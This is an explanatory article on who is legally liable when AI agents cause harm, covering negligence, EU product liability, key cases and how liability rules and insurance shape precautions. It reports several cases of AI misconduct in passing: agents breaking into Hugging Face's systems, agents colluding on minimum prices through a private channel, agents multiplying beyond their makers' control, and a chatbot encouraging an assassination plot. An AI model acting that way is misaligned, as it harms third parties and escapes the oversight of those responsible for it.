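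The verdict on who is culpable also depends heavily on the duties the operator chooses. When Du and Chen changed the duties but kept the causal facts the same, the verdict changed in 69.8% of cases. A deployer that writes the duties could require the employee to check every invoice and place no duty on itself. Its either-or rule might not appear in the log, because it chose the rule before the agents sent their first message. To trace the deployer's part, an investigator would need a record of who approved the rule, what alternatives they considered and what they knew about the reading agent's mistakes.

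## Who is legally liable for what an AI agent does?

No legal system treats an AI agent as a person that someone can sue or prosecute, so a claimant has to sue a human or a company. Who that is depends on the legal ground for the claim.

| Ground | What the claimant or prosecutor must show |
|---|---|
| Negligence | The defendant owed the claimant a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable person would, and so caused the harm |
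| Product liability | A product was defective and caused the harm, whether or not its maker was careless |
| Liability for others | The wrongdoer was working for the defendant and did wrong in the course of that work |
| Contract | The defendant made a binding promise and broke it |
| Crime | The defendant did or helped with something the law forbids, usually with intent, knowledge or recklessness |

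Lawyers also call a person or company that acts for someone else an "agent". "Legal agent" has that meaning in what follows.

### Negligence

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held the airline liable for wrong information from its chatbot. Jake Moffatt had asked the chatbot about reduced fares after a grandmother's death, and it said that passengers could apply for the discount within 90 days of buying a ticket. Air Canada didn't give the discount after a trip, as another page of its website explained, and it refused a refund. The airline argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot said. The tribunal treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website, found that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees.

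The decision doesn't bind other courts, and the facts were simple. One company ran the chatbot, the answer was plainly wrong, and a customer relied on it.

California has since ruled out a similar argument by statute. Under *Civil Code section 1714.46*, in force since January 1, 2026, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system can't assert as a defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The governor approved the bill that added this section, *Assembly Bill No. 316* (AB 316), on October 13, 2025.

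AB 316 removes one defence but doesn't make anyone liable. Defendants can still present evidence about causation, what they could have foreseen, and other people's fault. In the invoice example, the developer couldn't argue that the reading agent acted on its own, but it could still argue that it had no way to foresee the deployer's either-or rule. The change may therefore be modest, especially since Californians were already responsible for injuries they caused through a lack of ordinary care, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee noted in its analysis of the bill.

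The standard of ordinary care for running a team of agents is still unsettled. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) summarises an analysis in which the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz warns that conduct that seems reasonable today may look negligent once industry standards are established. Published experiments, such as those on agents that crowd onto one resource, may help establish those standards.

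Causation is less of an obstacle than it seems under the "but for" test. If two fires, each large enough to burn down a house, merge and destroy it, many courts treat both as causes, although neither was necessary. By the same reasoning, a company whose agent released a payment couldn't avoid liability just because someone else released it too. None of the five charging companies could avoid liability by arguing that the other four cars would have overloaded the transformer anyway. But the injured neighbour would still have to show that each company sued had been careless.

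Courts also often refuse to award negligence damages for purely financial losses unless the defendant had a special relationship with the claimant, as Air Canada had with a customer it invited to rely on its information. A business that loses $100,000 to a forged invoice would therefore usually have a better chance of recovering the money under its contracts.

### Defective products in the European Union

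An injured person in the EU will soon be able to bring a claim without proving carelessness. The Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after December 8, 2026. It expressly counts software as a product, but excludes free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a business.

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and loss of data. It excludes property used only for professional purposes and data used for professional purposes, and it covers only damage suffered by natural persons. The business in the invoice example therefore has no claim under the directive, because it is a company and has lost only money.

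Brain damage is a kind of injury that the directive covers, but the neighbour who suffered it would have to prove that a charging agent was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. A court judging this must consider how any ability to keep learning affects the product, and the foreseeable effects of other products that people can be expected to use with it. The second factor fits harm from several agents, but the companies could reply that five agents aren't "used together" merely because they share a transformer.

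Several rules make it easier to prove a case against a company that holds most of the evidence:

- **Disclosure.** Once a claimant has shown that the claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company fails to do so, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- **Broken safety rules and obvious malfunctions.** The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage.
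- **Complexity.** If proof is excessively difficult, for example because the technology is complex, the claimant needs to show only that a defect or its causal link to the harm is likely. The court then presumes it.

The company can rebut any of these presumptions. Disclosure also covers only evidence the company has, so it won't reveal unrecorded messages between agents.

Manufacturers can normally escape liability for a defect that arose after the product left their hands, unless the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within their control. This exception removes part of the problem Matthias described, because a manufacturer that can still update a learning agent may be liable for behaviour it didn't predict. The manufacturer can still defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time.

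The first charging company to cause a power cut might win with that defence, but the directive lets countries exclude it. Finland plans to keep its existing exclusion, while Germany will mostly allow the defence, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). The neighbour could therefore win in Finland but lose in Germany on the same facts.

If several companies are liable for the same damage, the claimant can recover full compensation from any one of them. That company can then seek contributions from the others under national law. The neighbour therefore does not have to calculate five shares, but must still prove that at least one agent was defective.

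### Who counts as the manufacturer of a team?

Under the directive, a company counts as a manufacturer if it builds software for its own use, or if it substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it into service. A deployer that assembles a team of agents from a bought model may therefore be the team's manufacturer, and the model's developer may be the manufacturer of a component.

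The maker of a defective component is also liable if the component made the whole product defective, unless the maker proves that the defect came from the design of the larger product. For example, if misread documents led to an injury, the model's developer could blame a release rule like the one in the invoice example, while the deployer could blame the model's misreading.

These rules suit fixed components better than agents that choose their own partners. Anita Srinivasan, writing on the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's blog, describes one company's coordinator handing work to a second company's agent, which then calls a third company's, a combination no human chose. Under the directive, a manufacturer is liable for a component that it integrated, or whose integration it authorised or consented to. A claimant could argue that a company consents in advance when it releases a coordinator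 that is free to recruit other agents, but courts haven't yet had the chance to decide this.

### National laws and the directive that failed

EU countries have until December 9, 2026 to turn the directive into national law, and many are running late. With less than four months to go, Reed Smith counted three that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws, seven at an early stage and five with no known public progress. Germany's parliament, the Bundestag, scheduled its vote for October 8 (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*) and passed the law that week, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Austria's government still hadn't sent a bill to parliament by December 4, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026).

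The delay matters because a person can't normally enforce a directive directly against a private company. In a country that misses the deadline, the neighbour would have to rely on existing national law, which courts must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can.

A second directive, the AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have helped people who sue for carelessness. In some cases, it would have let courts presume that a defendant's fault had caused what an AI system did. The Commission announced in 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement, and a seminar outline by the Deutsches Anwaltsinstitut, which trains German lawyers, lists it as abandoned. Businesses that lose money because of someone else's agent therefore still depend on each country's rules on fault.

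### A driver and a manufacturer

American product liability is mostly state law. *Benavides v. Tesla* shows how a jury can divide fault between a machine's maker and the person supervising it. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, with its driver-assistance system, Autopilot, switched on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it (Insurance Journal, 2026).

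In the Benavides case, Tesla blamed the driver. The same defense had worked in the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, where the driver had been drinking, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. But the victims in Benavides were bystanders, and the judge ruled that a reasonable jury could find Autopilot's design defective.

On August 1, 2025, the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It set compensation at $59 million for the death and $70 million for Angulo's injuries, according to the legal news site Exlitem. Tesla's share was about $42.6 million, because in Florida each defendant generally pays only for its own share of the fault. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages, so Tesla owed far more than its share of the compensation. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs.

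Under the EU directive, a third party's fault doesn't reduce a manufacturer's liability to the victim, so Tesla could have owed the full $129 million, less anything McGee had paid. It could then have tried to recover part of that from him. If the driver can't pay, the manufacturer bears the loss under the directive, rather than the victim, as in Florida. The directive doesn't provide for punitive damages, though.

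The trial judge upheld the verdict, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. On July 9, 2026, several groups filed arguments in support of Tesla. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that the company did nothing reprehensible enough to deserve punishment. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, asked the court to throw out the judgment or cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation. The reduced punitive damages would be about $128 million if the court counted only Tesla's share of the compensation. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) also objects to what it sees as a new duty to add non-standard safety features, and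 lists the appeal as pending.

American courts have often disagreed about whether software is a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over a teenager's suicide to go ahead against the chatbot company Character.AI and against Google, the alleged maker of a component. The parties later agreed to settle, so there was no verdict. Florida's attorney general has since sued OpenAI on a similar theory, according to PYMNTS.

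In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act. The bill would define AI systems as products nationwide and let people harmed by them sue developers in federal court.

### Acting on someone else's behalf

An employer is liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. This doctrine doesn't apply neatly to software, which isn't an employee and can't commit a legal wrong for which someone else would be liable. Frankfurt Kurnit expects courts to ask instead whether the company that deployed an agent authorised what it did. Krook adds that an ordinary agency relationship has two parties, whereas an AI agent follows instructions from both its developer and its user.

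The leading American case, *Mobley v. Workday*, concerns whether a software company can be the legal agent of the employers that use its product. Derek Mobley says he was rejected from scores of jobs after applying through Workday's recruitment software, which he says discriminates. Workday replied that employers made the decisions. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) reports that the court held Workday could plausibly be the employers' legal agent, because they had delegated to it the task of rejecting or advancing candidates. The court rejected the separate argument that Workday was an employment agency.

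On June 22, 2026, Judge Rita Lin also allowed claims under California's employment law to proceed, according to *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* by Maatman, Brown and Underwood. Their firm, Duane Morris, stresses that an employer's legal agent can be directly liable under that law for its own discrimination. The Next Web reports in *Workday must face California lawsuit over AI hiring bias, judge rules* that the judge allowed claims about Black applicants, women and people over 40 but dismissed one about Asian American applicants. The plaintiffs still have to prove the remaining claims.

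Workday's latest defence resembles the problem of many hands. In November 2026, it told the court that two companies had built the three disputed features, that the features had been trained on different data, and that each employer chose which to use and how to configure them. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) quotes Workday calling itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge".

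Workday also asked the court to break up the group of more than 15,000 people who have joined the age discrimination claim. The hearing is set for March 9, 2027 (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*). If the court agrees, the group's members would have to sue separately, and many might decide that a single rejected application isn't worth the cost of a lawsuit. A vendor could then be liable in principle but face few claims.

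Mills reports that Connecticut's SB 5, in force since October 1, 2026, bars employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims. In New York City, Local Law 144 on automated hiring tools carries penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day. An employer can't avoid these rules by blaming its vendor's software, though after the rulings in *Mobley* the vendor may also be liable.

Liability is harder to assign when a chain of agents comes from different companies. Srinivasan argues that authority breaks down when nobody approved the particular agents that did the work, and that AB 316 doesn't determine how several developers should share a loss. Her first point may be too strong. A person who lets a human representative hire subcontractors can be responsible for what the subcontractors do without having chosen each one, and a court could treat a coordinating agent's choices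 similarly. The lack of records is a more serious problem, because a deployer may not know which agents worked for it, and a claimant is much less likely to find out.

### Contracts made by agents

Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which most American states have adopted, programs can form a binding contract even if no human has reviewed the terms. A company can therefore be bound by a bad purchase its agent made.

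The law is harder to apply when it depends on what someone knew. In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court had to decide whether Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange, could cancel trades made by mistake. A fault on the exchange had led B2C2's trading program to sell at about 250 times the market price. Quoine argued that B2C2 must have known that nobody would willingly pay so much. Since the program knew nothing, the majority of the court looked at what its programmer had known when he wrote it. He hadn't known that anyone would trade by mistake, so B2C2 won.

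The court was dealing with a program that always gives the same response to the same input. An agent built on a language model might detect and exploit a pricing mistake that neither its developer nor its user had thought about. The programmer's knowledge would then be a poor substitute for the knowledge of a human trader.

Srinivasan describes Singapore's 2026 framework for AI agents as the first government framework aimed specifically at such systems. It is guidance, and it doesn't settle who is liable or give anyone a new right to sue. Claimants in Singapore still rely on ordinary contract and negligence law, though a court could treat the framework as evidence of what a careful company would do.

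### Dividing the loss by contract

Developers and deployers often agree in advance who will bear a loss. One may promise to reimburse the other, or limit how much it will pay. Suppose the invoice agents' developer limits its liability to $20,000 a year. If it broke a promise about how accurately the model reads invoices and the deployer lost $100,000 as a result, the deployer would normally recover at most $20,000.

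Such agreements can't take away an outsider's rights. Frankfurt Kurnit notes that they "do not bind consumers or regulators", and that courts may look closely at disclaimers by a company that in practice designed or controlled the agent. The EU directive forbids any contract term that limits a company's liability to the injured person.

A contract can still determine who pays in the end. If the injured neighbour recovers €1 million from one charging company, that company may be entitled to claim some or all of it from its software supplier, unless it has waived that right. The directive expressly upholds such a waiver in favour of a small software supplier, which might otherwise go bankrupt over one defect in a large manufacturer's product. Even a company with a right to reimbursement can recover only what the supplier is able to pay.

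Reed Smith advises companies to check whether their contracts say who must supply safety updates and who must provide the information needed to defend a claim. Access to information matters particularly for agents, because a deployer could be liable for a model's mistake but have no right to see the developer's test results, which might show that the developer already knew about the problem.

### Crimes that need intent

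Criminal law is the hardest to apply, because most serious crimes require a guilty state of mind. Krook discusses the case of Jaswant Singh Chail, who told a Replika chatbot in 2021 that he was an assassin and planned to kill Queen Elizabeth II. The chatbot replied "I'm impressed" and later called the plan "very wise". Chail was carrying a crossbow when police arrested him in the grounds of a royal residence, and the judge found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of why he acted.

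Under English law, a person who intentionally encourages a crime can be guilty of it as an accessory. Krook cites a case in which the court said that if a husband is told of a plan to kill his wife, replying "oh goody" would be enough. A human who had written the chatbot's messages might therefore have been convicted. But the chatbot couldn't have a guilty mind in the legal sense. The judge didn't focus on whether the company behind it was liable.

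A user who deliberately uses AI agents to commit a crime cannot claim to lack criminal intent. If the AI agents hire people who don't know about the crime, the "innocent agent" principle may protect those people. A user who asked only for something lawful lacks criminal intent. But recklessness is enough for some offences, so a user who knows that an AI agent tends to break into computers and runs it anyway could still be guilty.

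The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who intentionally access computers without authorisation. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did break in, but the published accounts don't suggest that anyone at OpenAI wanted them to. American prosecutors usually convict a company by showing that an employee committed the offence with the required state of mind, so the missed warnings would be more useful in a negligence claim than in a prosecution for hacking.

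Intent is easier to show when a company sends its agent to do the thing in dispute. In March 2026, a federal court used the same Act to block Perplexity's shopping agent, which logged into people's Amazon accounts at their request. The court held that the users' permission wasn't enough without Amazon's. PYMNTS reported in June that the case was before the Ninth Circuit, another federal appeals court.

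Price-fixing raises a related difficulty because Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, requires an agreement, so sellers who merely watch and match one another's prices don't break it. The agents in Anthropic's experiment that settled on minimum prices through a private channel reached something like an agreement, but their owners might never have known about it. A court would have to decide whether the agents' agreement counts as one between the owners.

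### Do developers escape?

Those who think existing law is enough can point out that courts and tribunals have so far handled such cases without a special category for AI. The tribunal in *Moffatt* treated a chatbot as part of a company's website, and the Benavides jury divided fault between a person and a manufacturer. In *Mobley*, the court relied on ordinary ideas about delegation to let claims proceed against a software company that says its customers made the decisions.

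Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, argues that essential gaps remain, especially for the developers of AI models. The invoice example supports this concern. The business can't use the EU directive because it lost only money. Negligence law may exclude such losses too, and the business's contract may limit the developer's liability to a fraction of the damage.

Whether this is unfair depends on what each side knew. If the developer had warned that the model misses some forgeries, and the deployer still chose to pay after a single approval, the deployer can reasonably be expected to bear most of the loss. That is much less reasonable if the developer had hidden test results showing that the model missed nearly all of them. Courts can sometimes set aside a contractual limit for fraud, but the deployer would first need to find those results. The EU directive's new right to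 evidence wouldn't help, because it applies only to claims for the kinds of damage the directive covers.

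## How should liability be divided so that harm is prevented?

A rule about who pays for past harm also affects how careful people will be in future. Even a fair division of a loss can leave everyone with too little reason to prevent it, because each party weighs the cost of a precaution against its own share of the loss rather than the whole loss.

### Three parties and a shared loss

Suppose a developer, a deployer and a user can each spend $30,000 a year on a precaution. The developer could train the model to flag doubtful cases, the deployer could hold back unusual payments, and the user could check the results. Without any precautions, the expected loss is $180,000 a year, and each precaution lowers it by $50,000, whether or not the others are taken. All three are worth taking, because together they cost $90,000 and save $150,000.

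If the parties split every loss equally, a party that spends $30,000 on prevention lowers its own payments by only about $16,700, so none of them spends the money. If one party has to pay for every loss, only that party spends it. If each party has to pay the whole loss separately, each saves $50,000 by spending $30,000, so they all do. The table gives the yearly results in thousands of dollars.

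| Rule | Who takes precautions | Cost of precautions | Expected loss left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each pays a third | Nobody | 0 | 180 | 180 |
| One party pays everything | That party | 30 | 130 | 160 |
| Each pays the whole loss | All three | 90 | 30 | 120 |

A party that is liable for all the harm could also pay the others to take precautions. A developer in this position would gain by paying the deployer $40,000 to take its precaution, but only if the developer could check that the deployer had taken it.

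Dividing liability among more parties makes each party's share smaller. *Tortfest* (Dillbary, 2013) sets out the usual argument with four bystanders, each of whom could prevent an expected harm of $100 at a cost of $60. Each expects to pay only $25 if the harm occurs, so nobody acts.

### Holmström's theorem

A cleverer way of dividing the loss doesn't solve this problem. Holmström (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, proved this for team members who share what they produce, and the reasoning also applies to people who share a loss. The theorem has several conditions:

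- Two or more parties choose their effort separately, and each cares only about its payment and the cost of its effort.
- Nobody can observe anyone else's effort, so payments can depend only on the total result.
- The payments always add up to exactly that result.
- Effort, its cost and the result all vary smoothly. More effort always helps, though not by more than the effort before it.
- The best outcome requires some effort from everyone.

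Under these conditions, no division of the result makes it worthwhile for every party to choose the best level of effort. Border's (2004) notes on the theorem, *Moral hazard in teams*, give a short version of the argument. In terms of losses, let *t*ᵢ(*L*) be what party *i* pays when the loss is *L*. At the best level of care, spending one more dollar on care prevents one more dollar of loss. A party will spend that dollar only if its own payment falls by a full dollar, so *t*ᵢ′(*L*) must equal 1 for every party. But the payments add up to *L*, so these slopes must add up to 1, whereas with three parties they would add up to 3. This short version works only if payments change smoothly with the loss, but Border's full proof also covers other rules.

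Similar arithmetic applies to the example, even though its precautions are all-or-nothing. If one party skips its precaution, nobody can tell which one it was, so the rule must raise all three payments. Each payment must rise by at least $30,000 to make skipping unprofitable, a total of $90,000, but the loss rises by only $50,000. If each precaution cost $15,000 instead, splitting the loss equally would be enough to make skipping unprofitable. Splitting a loss is therefore a problem mainly when precautions are expensive relative to each party's share of the benefit.

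One solution is to let the total payments exceed the loss, for example by making each party pay all of it. But this can shut down useful services. Suppose the service is worth $150,000 a year to the three parties. Taking every precaution costs $90,000 and still leaves $30,000 in harm, so the service is worth running. If each party must pay the full $30,000, however, their total bill is $180,000, and they will shut the service down.

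In *Total Liability for Excessive Harm*, Cooter and Porat (2004) avoid this by charging each party only for harm above the level that would remain if everyone took proper care. In the example, nobody would pay while the expected loss stayed at $30,000, but if one party skipped its precaution, each of the three would owe $50,000. They illustrate the rule with five factories that put 600 units of pollution into a river when the target is 500. Each factory is liable for all 100 excess units, so together they cut pollution to the target and owe nothing.

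Their rule works well for frequent, measurable harm, such as small payment errors across thousands of invoices. It works poorly for rare disasters, because nobody can tell from a single fire whether the risk was too high beforehand. It also makes careful parties pay when another party is careless.

### Negligence and strict liability

Another solution is a negligence rule, under which a party pays only if it took too little care. In the three-party example, any party that skipped its precaution would owe at least the $50,000 of harm that this caused, so spending $30,000 on the precaution would be cheaper. All three would take precautions, and the victims would bear the remaining $30,000 of harm. This works only if a court can tell who took which precaution, which is one reason to keep logs of what agents do.

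Under strict liability, a party pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) explains that either strict liability or negligence can produce the right amount of care when only one party can prevent the harm. Suppose that party spends *x* on care, which leaves a probability *p*(*x*) of an accident that causes harm *h*. Under strict liability, its expected cost is *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*. This is also the expected cost to society, so the party chooses the *x* that is best for society. Under negligence, it spends just enough to avoid liability, which is the same amount if the court has set the standard of care correctly.

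A negligence rule can lead companies to run more agents than strict liability would. Suppose one more agent would earn a company $20,000. Running it carefully costs $5,000 and still causes $18,000 of expected harm, so society loses $3,000. Under negligence, the company would run the agent because it doesn't pay for harm that occurs despite proper care. Under strict liability, it would have to pay for that harm, so it wouldn't run the agent.

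Negligence and strict liability can both discourage useful work. Under negligence, a company may take more precautions than are worthwhile because it fears a court will misjudge its care. Strict liability can stop a company from offering a service whose benefits go mainly to people who don't pay for it. For example, the maker of a free agent that warns people about scams would have to pay for the agent's mistakes, even though it would earn nothing when the warnings worked.

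When a loss is divided by fault, the percentages may also partly reflect who the jury wants to pay. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026) notes that Colorado's 2026 law on automated decisions divides liability between developers and deployers in discrimination cases by relative fault. The paper also cites Best and Donohue, who compared states where victims get nothing if they are mostly to blame with states where they still get something. Juries were less likely to put more than half the fault on the victim in states where that would leave the victim with nothing.

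### A fire with three owners

Harm from an interaction between agents can require a different rule. Suppose a shop, a haulier and a warehouse each have an agent on a freight platform run by a fourth company. The shop's agent lists a pallet of damaged batteries as "returned electronics" and puts the details in an attached note. The haulier's agent passes on the listing without the note, and the warehouse's agent stores the pallet next to some paint. The batteries catch fire and destroy a neighbour's house, a loss of $900,000.

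If any of the three agents had checked for batteries, the fire wouldn't have happened. Suppose the chance of such a fire is 1% a year, so the expected loss is $9,000 a year, and checking costs each owner $4,000 a year. One check is worth its cost, but three prevent no more harm than one. If the owners split the loss equally, each saves only $3,000 by checking, so nobody does. If courts expect all three to check, the owners will spend $12,000 a year to avoid an expected loss of $9,000.

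The platform could instead refuse any listing that doesn't state whether the goods include batteries. If this costs $2,000 a year, the platform is what the legal scholar Guido Calabresi called the cheapest cost avoider, the party that can prevent the harm for the least money. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that liability for agents should fall on this party. But it adds that if several parties can each reduce the harm, a party that faces no liability will tend to do too little. That warning applies more to the case of the developer, deployer and user, whose precautions each prevented separate losses, than to the fire, where one precaution is enough.

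Some precautions work only in combination. Guttel and co-authors show that liability can then lead to too much care. Suppose two companies must each spend $30,000 to prevent an expected loss of $50,000. The precautions cost $60,000 in total, which is more than they save. But once one company has acted, the other could prevent the whole loss for $30,000, and a court that looks only at the second company may call it careless if it doesn't.

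The "but for" test causes the opposite problem. Lando (2018), in *But-for Causation with Multiple Injurers*, shows that one party's carelessness can reduce the effect of another's, so everyone may remain careless. Under this test, the five charging companies would owe nothing and have no reason to change.

### When someone can't pay

Suppose a court gives each owner a third of the blame for the fire, which cost the neighbour $900,000, but the haulier has only $100,000. Under several liability, each owner owes only its own share, so the neighbour receives $700,000. Under joint and several liability, the neighbour can collect the full amount from those who can pay (Hylton, 2016, *Joint and Several Liability, and Vicarious Liability*). If the shop and warehouse split what the haulier can't pay, each pays $400,000.

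Joint and several liability protects the neighbour by letting them recover the whole loss from any of the three owners, though only once. If all three can pay and they settle up equally among themselves, each bears a third, as under several liability. If the haulier can't pay, the others must cover its share, and that risk gives them more reason to be careful and to avoid partners without money. But a shop with large assets may refuse to deal with small hauliers, even careful ones.

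Neither rule does much to change the haulier's behaviour. It can't lose more than $100,000, so a 1% yearly risk of fire costs it at most $1,000 a year on average, less than a check would cost. Shavell's remedies include requiring minimum assets, regulating safety directly, and making someone with control over the party that causes the harm liable for it.

### Objective standards instead of intent

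In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) worry that people could escape liability that depends on intent by using an AI agent for work a person used to do. They propose judging the agent's conduct by an objective standard, such as what a reasonable person would have done, and holding the people and companies behind the agent liable. For work that requires special loyalty to a client, the standard would be the highest level of care. Where the law still requires intent, courts would presume that an agent intended the reasonably foreseeable consequences of its actions.

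The law sometimes protects human freedom by requiring proof of intent or knowledge. In the United States, a public figure who sues for defamation must show that the speaker knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored the truth. Without this rule, people might be afraid to say true things. Ayres and Balkin argue that a program has no such freedom to protect. But its developer could respond to the risk of lawsuits by making it refuse to discuss public figures, and its users would lose accurate information.

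Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, think the law can treat some AI conduct as intentional and attribute it to people without giving the AI any legal status. Hyperdimensional's *A Legal Framework for AI Agents* objects to complex schemes because nobody can foresee every situation they will have to cover. It favors adapting the law of human agents case by case. This objection is weaker against Ayres and Balkin's proposal, which mostly extends standards that courts already use.

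In the fire, an objective standard would stop the haulier from arguing that its agent didn't know the note mattered. It wouldn't determine how to divide the loss among the three owners, or whether one careful check would have been enough.

### Strict liability for catastrophes

The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) proposes a model law that would make developers of the most powerful AI systems strictly liable for catastrophes, including those that cause at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. Victims wouldn't have to prove carelessness or a defect, and if several such developers were involved, each would be liable for the whole loss. Deployers and users would be exempt from the new liability but could still be sued under existing law.

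According to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), the law professor Ryan Calo doubts that courts would impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, so new legislation may be necessary. An institute argues that victims can't prove what went wrong inside a developer's laboratory, and that developers use contracts to push liability onto smaller businesses. A model law would cancel contracts that make others reimburse these developers.

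Geistfeld (2026) objects in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that strict liability could hurt the people it is supposed to protect if it raised their insurance costs by more than the extra safety was worth. The threshold is another weakness, because a developer would face no new liability for $900 million of property damage, or for the battery fire, which is far too small to qualify.

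### Insurance and its exclusions

*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) proposes requiring AI developers to carry liability insurance. The government would set the minimum cover, and insurers would decide which precautions to require. Weil contrasts this with the FRONTIER Act, a US House bill that would make the largest developers hire licensed auditors. An auditor that wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient, whereas an insurer that underestimates a risk has to pay for its mistake.

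In the fire case, owners would need insurance too, since the main problem is that the haulier lacks money. The European Parliament proposed compulsory insurance for some operators of high-risk AI (Faure and Li, 2022). If the haulier's policy covered at least $300,000, the neighbour could recover in full even under several liability.

Insurance can also weaken the incentive to take care. An insurer that can see how careful its customers are can charge the careless ones more. If it can't see this, Shavell explains, full cover would leave customers with little reason to be careful, so insurers usually offer only partial cover. Insurers mostly can't see which AI models their customers run or whether those customers have safeguards, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CSIS.

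Many insurers are preparing to leave AI out of their ordinary policies. CSIS reports that more than 60 filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and that state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests. One standard exclusion removes injury and property damage "arising out of generative artificial intelligence" from general business policies (Insurance Journal, 2026). If the shop, haulier and warehouse all had this exclusion, the neighbour might have to rely on the three businesses' own assets for compensation.

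Joe Lam, who helped write the standard AI exclusions, told Insurance Journal that without them insurers might refuse to cover some businesses at all. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Almost every business process may soon involve some AI, so insurers and customers could argue over whether AI caused a particular loss.

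Some insurers see AI liability as a business opportunity. Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026) reports on a new policy for businesses whose agents act on their behalf. But CSIS says specialist AI policies usually pay at most $25–50 million per customer. Insurers also rely on most of their customers not having losses at the same time, and many businesses use the same few models, so one fault could cause thousands of claims at once.

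Weil argues that insurers can start covering smaller catastrophes without years of accident data, though he accepts that private insurance can't cover the largest ones. Insurers covered satellite launches before there was any record of losses, and they can charge more when a risk is unclear. For larger disasters, he suggests making every leading developer pay part of the cost of a catastrophe that any of them causes, as American nuclear operators do. This would give developers a reason to care about their rivals' safety. These payments should supplement the responsible developer's own liability, because spreading the cost would otherwise weaken that developer's reason to be careful.

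### Old animal law and registered agents

Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain at Harvard propose sorting agents by how dangerous they are and whether someone is responsible for them. Their model is medieval English law on dogs and wild animals, according to Farrar (2026), in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*

| | Someone is responsible | Nobody is responsible |
|---|---|---|
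| **Low danger** | "Pomeranian": a city's chatbot gives bad advice | "Fox": an open model, copied and changed by thousands of people, gives bad coding advice |
| **High danger** | "Pit bull": a hospital's system decides which patients to treat first | "Wolf": a network of agents earns money and creates more agents after its makers lose control |

Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (2026) compares AI agents to animals. Owners would be liable for harm done by low-risk agents (Pomeranians) and would face stricter rules for dangerous ones (pit bulls). The hardest cases are agents with no identifiable owner to sue (wolves). Weinstock told the Gazette that so many layers of agents might one day report to one another that nobody could trace a harm to the person who started them. One of his suggestions is that a bank's website could refuse any agent that doesn't carry identification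 of its owner.

An agent's category may be hard to determine before it causes harm. Farrar presents OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face as one version of the wolf scenario, but OpenAI owned those agents and could be sued, so they were closer to escaped pit bulls. A system that classifies agents one at a time can also miss danger that comes from their combination, as in the battery fire. All three agents there did routine freight work and had known owners, so each would probably count as a Pomeranian.

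Identifying an AI agent's owner helps only if the owner can pay. Arbel and co-authors (2026) propose an "A-corp", a company that humans own but AI systems run. It could own property, make contracts and be sued. The AI systems would need the company's resources to achieve their goals, so the threat of losing those resources should influence what they do. But the haulier could put its agent in an A-corp with almost no assets and risk even less than before. Requiring A-corps to hold minimum assets or insurance would reduce this problem.

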